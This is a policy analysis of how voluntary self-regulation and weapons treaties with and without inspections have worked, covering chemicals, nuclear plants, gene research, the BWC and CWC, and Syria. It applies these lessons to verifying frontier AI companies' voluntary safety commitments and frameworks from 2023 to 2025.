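The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of these pieces working together, but slowly. In December 1985 the institute found serious weaknesses there. *Peach Bottom chronology*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns against the industry, counts 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. In January the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, that its standards were "unacceptably low" and that he didn't expect the pattern to change on its own.

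In June 1986 the NRC fined the company for repeated errors by its operators, and a senior official wrote to the chairman about their complacency, but the problems continued. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that on March 24, 1987, the agency received information that operators had been seen sleeping in the control room. A week later the agency ordered the plant to shut down. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months. On at least two occasions, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at the same time.

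The peer inspectors had therefore spotted the weakness more than a year before the shutdown, but they had no power to close the plant. The NRC had that power, but it learned about the sleeping from a tip. Neither visits every two years nor the agency's own inspectors caught what happened on the night shift. AI companies also do much of their riskiest work where visitors wouldn't see it, so a channel for employees to report problems may be as useful as another audit.

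Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million in plant changes, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the agency's history, but at most half a percent of the total. Almost all of L, the loss from being caught, came from the agency's power to shut the plant down. The agency had already imposed a fine in 1986, but operators continued to sleep on duty.

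The institute's opinion seemed to carry more weight after the shutdown. In a new report it called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's president resigned in February 1988 (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). Two years earlier, when the plant was still running, the institute had been ignored.

This is good evidence that peer inspection is stronger with a regulator behind it, but weaker evidence that the institute made nuclear power safer overall. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with concentrated industries, and it is one of their reasons for studying chemicals instead. Safety could also have improved without the institute, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and the utilities had just seen another utility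 lose a reactor. It is plausible that the institute helped, but nobody has measured its effect as carefully as that of self-regulation in the chemical industry, where the results were disappointing.

### The pause in gene research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew how dangerous this recombinant DNA might be. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from cancer-causing viruses into them. The letter had no legal force, and no one was responsible for checking who followed it.

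The pause held, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. Researchers with NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. Companies without NIH money did not have to follow them, and bills in Congress to extend the rules to everyone failed.

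People mostly assumed, rather than knew, that scientists were complying with the pause. Biologists in a small field hear what their colleagues are doing, and a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results without revealing the breach. But a clean record of about seven months is a modest achievement. Most of these researchers lost little by waiting, since their rivals were waiting too and the conference was already planned.

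After 1976, local committees reviewed experiments at the universities, and some breaches became known. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to isolate the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from a report in *Science*. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval, and lost federal grants as a result. Breaking the rules could therefore have consequences, at least when someone found out. Competition may have contributed to the insulin breach.

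Much less was known about companies. The NIH invited them to submit their projects for review, but it could not inspect them, and a company that stayed silent broke no rule. The fact that no recombinant organism caused an epidemic does not prove that the system worked, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The dangers turned out to be much smaller than the scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Mostly harmless experiments would have caused no epidemic even if half the companies had ignored the guidelines.

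The episode supports using short voluntary pauses when there are few participants and all of them expect binding rules to follow soon. It also suggests that a government can enforce a standard without a new statute if it pays for the work. Funding probably gives governments less influence over AI, because frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors. A government that buys their products could still make meeting a safety standard a condition of the contract.

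### How far the likeness to AI holds

Four features seem to matter most when comparing these cases with AI.

| | Chemical makers | Nuclear utilities | Gene researchers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | 26 utilities around 2010 | Few laboratories at first, many within years | Six companies signed the 2026 accord |
| Damage from one member's accident | Shared through reputation | Shared by every plant | Shared through the threat of legislation | Partly shared |
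| Regulator | Several, but none enforced the code | One that could close a plant | A funder that could withdraw grants | No US agency that licenses frontier models |
| Rivalry | Strong | Weak | Strong for credit, later for profit | Very strong |

The group of AI companies is small enough for self-regulation to look promising, since each of the six can watch the other five. But all six are American, and one serious developer outside the group could be enough to make them worry about competition. The nuclear institute never had this problem, because a Soviet reactor couldn't take a Pennsylvania utility's customers.

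Being "hostages of each other" can weaken companies' self-regulation as well as encourage it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the damage often falls on the whole industry rather than one firm. This gives companies a reason to found a program together, but also gives each a reason to leave the work to the others. AI companies probably share less of the damage. The public may have trouble telling one chemical company from another, but it knows the big chatbots by name, and a customer who loses faith in one can switch to another within minutes. If OpenAI's models break into someone else's computers, Anthropic might face more suspicion from lawmakers and still gain customers.

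The clearest difference from nuclear power is that frontier AI developers in the US don't need a license, so no agency can withdraw one. If a private AI institute sent a developer a letter like Pate's in January 1986, the developer could ignore it, and there would be no agency to order a shutdown the following year. Even admirers of the nuclear institute haven't usually proposed it as a substitute for government. In 2010, when a White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reports.

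Rivalry between AI companies may be the hardest feature to change. An engineer from one nuclear utility can inspect another's control room because the two companies serve different regions, and neither will lose customers because of what the engineer learns. An OpenAI researcher who inspected Google's training runs would learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets. The companies would have good reason to refuse such inspections, and antitrust lawyers might also object. Scientific American's *Safety First* notes that even the oil industry might need an exemption from antitrust law to copy the nuclear inspections. An AI version would probably need inspectors who work for none of the competitors, which is one argument for embedded evaluators from outside organizations.

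The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the right comparison depends on the kind of AI. If many people can easily build dangerous AI, its governance may have to resemble that of gene research. If AI poses serious and broad risks, requires enormous resources and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, it may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. Today's frontier models are closer to the second description, since training one takes a huge number of specialized chips in large data centers. This could change if developers find much cheaper training methods, or if someone releases the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download.

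A law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and economists needed that data to show that the program wasn't reducing pollution. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries. No public register records how many dangerous capabilities developers failed to test for, and the companies that made no promises report even less than the ones that did. A legislature that wanted to test voluntary commitments fairly could start by requiring every frontier developer to report the same few facts, such as which tests it ran before a release, how long they took and what went wrong afterward.

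## Two weapons treaties, one without inspections and one with them

Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which each ban a whole class of weapons. Both are binding, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspections add to a legal ban. The comparison is imperfect because nerve gas factories are easier to find than germ laboratories, which is one reason governments agreed to inspections only for chemical weapons.

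### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A company may still grow anthrax to make a vaccine, and an army may grow a little to test its masks. Whether a laboratory breaks the treaty therefore depends on its purpose and on how much it makes, and both are hard to see from outside.

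Governments had several reasons to accept a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union had refused to admit foreign inspectors in one arms negotiation after another. Western officials also doubted that inspections would work, since a weapons program could fit into a few ordinary-looking laboratories. The United States thought it was giving up little, because President Richard Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, after a review found that germ weapons had limited military use. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

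Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons were more useful. Around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, they were expanding their program under cover of Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until defectors supplied the evidence, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the treaty's failure on the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

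Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had ended their biological weapons program. His claim may be partly an excuse, but if some Soviet officials did believe the program continued, Nixon gave up a weapon without giving them the reassurance that should have come with it.

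The Soviet Union faced very few consequences for the breach. Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's claims with Moscow privately, partly to protect other agreements. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the protocol wouldn't catch a determined cheater and would expose defense research and company secrets. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, since a competitor could learn a lot from a microbe strain or a production method. Two months later, *The New York Times*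 reported that US agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The projects were arguably legal, but an inspector would have had trouble telling them apart from a weapons program.

Members instead have a voluntary exchange of information, agreed in 1986 and extended in 1991. They are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, defense research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In many years fewer than half of them have sent a report, and nobody is responsible for checking the reports. In practice this binding treaty relies on much the same evidence as Responsible Care, under which chemical companies graded themselves.

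### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has, destroy them under inspection, and report every year on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's founders modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

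The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin that have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The rules also cover many ordinary chemical plants, because their owners could convert some of them to weapons production. In 2025, inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were to ordinary plants, 49 to Schedule 2 sites, 11 to Schedule 1 sites and 10 to Schedule 3 sites.

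Inspectors give an ordinary plant five days' notice and normally stay no more than a day. They compare the site with what the state declared and look for signs of Schedule 1 production. Thousands of plants are eligible, so a single plant can go many years without a visit. The OPCW plans 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but its head warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security in some countries might prevent it from completing that year's visits.

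The record on stockpiles is more impressive. Eight states declared 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it, according to NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. Arias (2024), in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, writes that this work ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared rocket. Some older weapons remain. At the end of January 2026, Japan still had to destroy about 25,000 of the 174,417 declared weapons that its army abandoned in China.

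If a member suspects that another is hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of notifying the suspected state, which may not refuse them. The state can cover equipment or lock away papers unrelated to the suspicion, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them into the site. In that time it could move a truckload of shells, but it probably couldn't remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory.

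In the treaty's first quarter-century, no member requested a challenge inspection, and a right to inspect does little to deter a state that expects nobody to use it. A government that accuses another looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and it may lose its source if it reveals how it knew. NIPP (2026), from an American think tank skeptical of arms control, adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington's handling of Pasechnik's claims fits that description.

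Chemical companies helped design the inspections. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which required its members to follow Responsible Care, advised American negotiators, and companies in several countries let governments rehearse inspections at their plants. The rehearsals helped negotiators find ways to protect trade secrets, such as letting inspectors read a sensitive document at the plant but not take it away. British officials also consulted their chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect, according to DESNZ, the UK department that administers it.

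The companies had selfish reasons to cooperate. They didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The companies' own code had never led to an expulsion, but they were willing to admit international inspectors when their foreign competitors had to do the same.

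### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria joined the chemical treaty in September 2013 under threat of American airstrikes. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, about 1,300 tons of chemical agents. In 2014, during Syria's civil war, an international operation removed the declared chemicals from the country, all of which were later destroyed.

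The declaration was false, however. The OPCW has raised 26 issues with it since 2014, and by March 2026 had resolved only 7 of them. Some involve large amounts of nerve agent or munitions that may never have appeared in the declaration. Meanwhile, government forces attacked civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine in Douma in 2018. (Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that states don't have to declare it, so destroying the declared stockpile could never have prevented the chlorine attacks.)

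Inspectors knew that something was wrong but depended on Assad's government for access to the places where they could have proved it. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) says they had long suspected deliberate fraud but lacked material proof. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that struck Ghouta. Syria's envoy counted more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. The OPCW says that over 100 sites beyond the original 26 may have been involved in the program.

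Even when a government is friendly, evidence can be lost if an inspection is delayed. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep them where they were, but its inspectors could not visit until the area was safe. When they arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had taken them to a scrapyard on December 24 and destroyed them there. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria promised to investigate.

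The penalties for Assad's deception were slow, and the heaviest came from outside the treaty. The United States carried out airstrikes after the attacks in Khan Shaykhun and Douma. In 2017 Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, so in 2018 the treaty's members authorized the OPCW to identify attackers in Syria on its own. By January 2026 it had identified the attackers in seven cases. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state, according to AP (2026). They restored the rights in July 2026.

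Losing a vote in The Hague presumably mattered little to a government fighting a civil war. In the inequality p × L ≥ G, the inspectors had raised p, the chance of detection, but L, the loss the treaty itself imposed on a violator who was caught, was close to zero. Russia was still disputing the findings in September 2026. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador accused the OPCW of politicizing its investigation.

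Verification failed in Syria, but less completely than in the Soviet case. The inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tons of chemicals that Assad could otherwise have used, and they documented his dishonesty in a list of unresolved issues years before his fall. Nobody had a comparable list for Biopreparat. Both governments still kept their secrets until insiders talked or the regime collapsed, which supports protecting whistleblowers even where inspectors have strong legal powers.

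Those powers are also more limited than they sound. The head of the OPCW told its members in March 2026 that his staff had no authority to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan on their own initiative. They need a properly supported request from a member state, and none had arrived by then.

### Why states keep inspectors out

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance would also reveal things it has good reason to hide, such as the weak points of a military base. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off. A common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but the paper finds this incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

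In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Let τ (tau) be the chance that the watcher detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ (lambda) the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. The attempt costs k, and success is worth D more to the arming state than being punished. S is the total benefit that the deal creates, and so the most the watcher could offer as a reward for good behavior. If the next period counts for about as much as the present one, the arming state can be deterred when

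[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × D − k.

The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it. The reward is lost if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails but the watcher notices. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 20, D = 60 and k = 2, that profit is 10, and τ must be at least 0.375 to deter cheating.

There is also a maximum level of openness that can support an agreement. As the state opens up, its rival learns more about how to defeat it, and at some point the rival would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point is τ = 0.6, any level of openness between 0.375 and 0.6 can support an agreement. If it is 0.3, no agreement is possible, although both states would be better off with one. Without this limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to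 cheat, because the state could open up until its rival was sure to notice any cheating.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its programs for banned weapons by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow it. This behavior looked like that of a state hiding weapons, and the Americans had no safe way to tell the difference. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which Coe and Vaynman think contributed to the war in 2003.

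The trade-off is milder when the banned activity is large, slow and hard to disguise. For example, a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few big facilities, is easier to check than a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. The trade-off is also milder when a civilian company owns the plant, because inspectors learn fewer military secrets there than at a weapons factory.

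Differences between the weapons help explain why only the chemical treaty got inspectors. A militarily useful supply of nerve gas weighs many tons, and the civilian plants that could make it are mostly large and have little to do with national defense. A biological weapons program can be much smaller, and its operators can destroy the stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. Inspectors would therefore need far more access, often to places with commercial or defense secrets.

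### Restraint without a treaty

States have sometimes limited their weapons without a binding agreement or inspections. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from its surface ships. Eight days later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without signing a treaty or sending inspectors to confirm the cuts.

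This was a success for informal promises, but the conditions were unusual. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments worried that some of these weapons might end up in the wrong hands. Each side probably wanted to make most of the cuts anyway, and Gorbachev's quick reply made it easier for Bush to continue. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises on ground-launched weapons, and without inspections neither side could settle the dispute.

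Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from a wider set of cases that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it works. Countries have broken binding treaties, including a pre-First World War ban on poison gas, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during much of the Cold War without a formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states observe limits mostly because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind.

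They name several conditions for success. The weapon shouldn't be too valuable to the military compared with the horror or instability it causes. The rule should be clear, states should be able to avoid breaking it by accident, and each needs some way to tell whether the others comply. It also helps if only a few countries need to agree. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but this restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. The ban on poison gas failed partly because it covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could open canisters of chlorine at Ypres in 1915 and claim to have followed the rule.

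These cases are evidence against relying on binding law alone, but not against verification. Restraint in anti-satellite testing works partly because a rival can observe a test in space from the ground. The Soviet germ program was nearly invisible, so the United States couldn't have responded in kind even if it had wanted to. Comparing the success rates of treaties and informal restraint can also mislead, because governments tend to negotiate detailed treaties when the temptation to cheat is strong and rely on informal restraint when it is weak. If both succeed about equally often, the treaties may have restrained governments more.

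A binding treaty also does not guarantee that inspections will continue. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but Russia halted inspections under the treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but Wasil and colleagues point out that confirming this became much harder.

### What the treaties suggest about AI

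AI meets one of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions fairly well, because an agreement may need few parties at first if only the United States and China have developers at the frontier. It meets their condition on military value poorly. They observe that arms control works most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and many governments expect AI to be decisive. A government that sees AI as a race with "no second place" will want a very high level of verification before it accepts a limit.

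Civilian use makes the rule itself harder to write. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma for states that want to curb a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The chemical treaty bans chlorine as a weapon but leaves it legal for water treatment. A similar rule for AI would have to single out dangerous uses or capabilities, but a model that finds flaws in software can help either a defender or an attacker. Inspectors may find defensive and offensive uses at least as hard to tell apart as a vaccine laboratory and a germ weapons plant.

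Private ownership may make frontier AI only slightly easier to inspect. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that it should help, since a commercial site should contain fewer state secrets than a military one. But several AI developers also work for the US military, and a data center can hold model weights worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The companies' attitude will probably matter too. Chemical makers supported inspections that protected their secrets and applied to their rivals, while drug companies resisted visits that seemed to threaten their own secrets. AI companies could support or resist inspections, depending on how much an inspector needs to see.

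Large data centers are the best reason to compare AI with chemical weapons instead of germ weapons. They take up a lot of land, use huge amounts of electricity and contain specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Lamberth and Scharre think controlling computing power could work especially well during training, the most demanding stage, even if some chips evade the controls. Checking what those chips are doing is a separate problem. But training methods keep improving, so developers need less computing power to get the same result. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only a sixteenth as much to reach the same level, and could use a smaller site that is easier to hide.

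Software is much harder to inspect than a factory. If a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its code, a state can pass an inspection and install the banned version that night. Copying is a bigger problem, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, anyone who downloaded the file had a working copy, and Meta couldn't get it back. Inspectors in Kentucky could watch the last declared rocket being destroyed, but nobody could be equally sure that the last copy of a model had been deleted. A limit on dangerous models would therefore have to take effect before training finishes.

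## What companies promised governments in 2023 and 2024, and what they did

Leading AI companies made their first joint safety promises to the US government on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. The commitments did not provide for inspectors or have the force of a treaty. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

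The White House and the companies described the commitments as temporary. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When a second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action." Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not passed a law on the same issues, so the commitments arguably still apply under their own terms.

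### Eight promises, some firmer than others

The commitments differ a lot in how easily anyone could catch a company breaking them. The first concerns red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

| Commitment | Firmest part | Loosest part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models | Both staff and outside experts take part, and five areas of risk get attention | No minimum amount of testing |
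| 2. Share information on risks | Set up or join a forum for safety standards | Companies only "work toward" sharing |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Only people whose jobs require it have access, and a program looks for insider threats | An "appropriately secure" environment |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Offer a bounty or prize, or add AI to an existing program | No duty to fix what they find |
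| 5. Mark AI-made audio and images | Provide a tool that recognizes the company's own output | No deadline, and nothing on text |
| 6. Report what models can and can't do | A public report for each significant new release | Companies judge which dangerous findings are responsible to disclose |
| 7. Research risks to society | Almost nothing | "Empowering" safety teams and "protecting children" |
| 8. Use AI on problems such as cancer | Almost nothing | "Support" for research and education |

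Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excludes a model that only matches the best one available. A company that caught up with the leader could release an equally dangerous model without having to test it or report on it. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a company's lawyers could defend that reading.

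*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, also points out that the commitments don't specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or even require that senior staff see them. The commitments also have no rule for when a company may let anyone download a model's weights. A developer could find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, report the finding, release the model anyway and claim to have kept every specific promise.

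### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the commitments so far. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the fourth commitment became two indicators, one for whether the company had set up a bounty or contest for flaws in its AI and one for whether its existing bounty program included AI systems.

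The researchers then searched for public evidence on each company. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship as of December 31, 2024. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently and had to give a source and a quotation. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score. A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators that it met.

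The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 indicators, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, or 4. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 42.5 percent. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that difference, since both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring date. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business was closer to what the commitments described.

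Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. The commitment has three indicators: security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and a limit on which staff have access. OpenAI got credit for the first and third because it had described secure research environments for its models and an internal service that controls access to the weights. The researchers found no public evidence of an insider-threat program, so OpenAI scored two out of three, or 67 percent.

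Anthropic also got 67 percent, but for meeting a different two of the three indicators. It had described its security practices and an insider-risk program. It lost the third point because it had written about tools for managing access without specifically saying that they restricted access to the weights. Microsoft also met two indicators, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other 11 companies met none.

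Some of the scores depend on debatable choices. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but nine of the 16 companies made no such models and received the points automatically. Without those points, the overall average would be about 48 percent. If Palantir, which doesn't appear to train frontier models, had also received automatic points for securing model weights, the average in that category would have been about 23 percent instead of 17. All 30 indicators also count equally toward the total, so a training course for workers counts as much as a program to catch spies.

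The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. They awarded about half of the points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. On average, the scorers disagreed on seven indicators per company, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much. The gap between the July and September groups is probably too wide for scoring disagreements to explain.

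### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no qualifying public evidence, and a company may do much more than it publishes. It would be surprising if Anthropic let every employee access its model weights, even if its policy didn't rule that out. Adobe was attacking its own image generator to find flaws, but it got no credit for internal red-teaming because it hadn't made clear which risks the testing covered.

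A company may also do less than its score suggests. Nobody tested whether OpenAI's access service works. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Salesforce said its bounty program satisfied the fourth commitment but didn't specify whether the program covered its AI systems.

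Nobody outside the companies knows the rate at which they kept their promises, and the 52 percent figure doesn't measure it. This is partly a weakness of the study, but mostly a weakness of the commitments. Only the sixth, on public reports, gives outsiders a way to check anything. More than a year after most of the companies signed, four researchers with a list of specific questions couldn't establish whether 11 of the 16 guarded their model weights in the promised ways. All 11 might have had excellent security, but a government relying on the same public evidence couldn't have distinguished them from companies that had done nothing.

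Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. They concede that publishing everything about a company's defenses would help thieves. But at least one company had met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose that much without great danger.

More disclosure would only partly solve the problem. A company that says on its website that it has a program to detect insider threats earns a point in the study, but it has only made a more specific promise. To verify that promise, someone independent has to look at the access records, and the White House commitments gave nobody that job.

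### Seoul and its deadline

The next round of promises came on May 21, 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. At least one part of these commitments was something anyone could check. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

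The companies repeated the eight White House practices and promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards, by the next AI summit, which began in France on February 10, 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, required each framework to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme," a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found between testing and release.

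Each company was to set its own thresholds, though, with government input only "as appropriate." Companies could also withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would do disproportionate harm, and they had to explain only "how, if at all," outsiders would help assess the risks. The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't appoint anyone to do so.

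METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. For xAI, an earlier version of the list included only a draft. By December 2025, the list included a finished xAI framework, and the status of the original 16 companies was as follows.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before they made the pledge | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
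| Published a first framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Had only a draft at first and finished it later | xAI |
| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Had still published none in December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, apparently Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Magic and Nvidia have since published frameworks, bringing the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to twelve.

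A company can publish a document without keeping its whole pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfill every component of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had each published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are one advocacy group's judgment, but they provide useful information that a simple count of documents leaves out.

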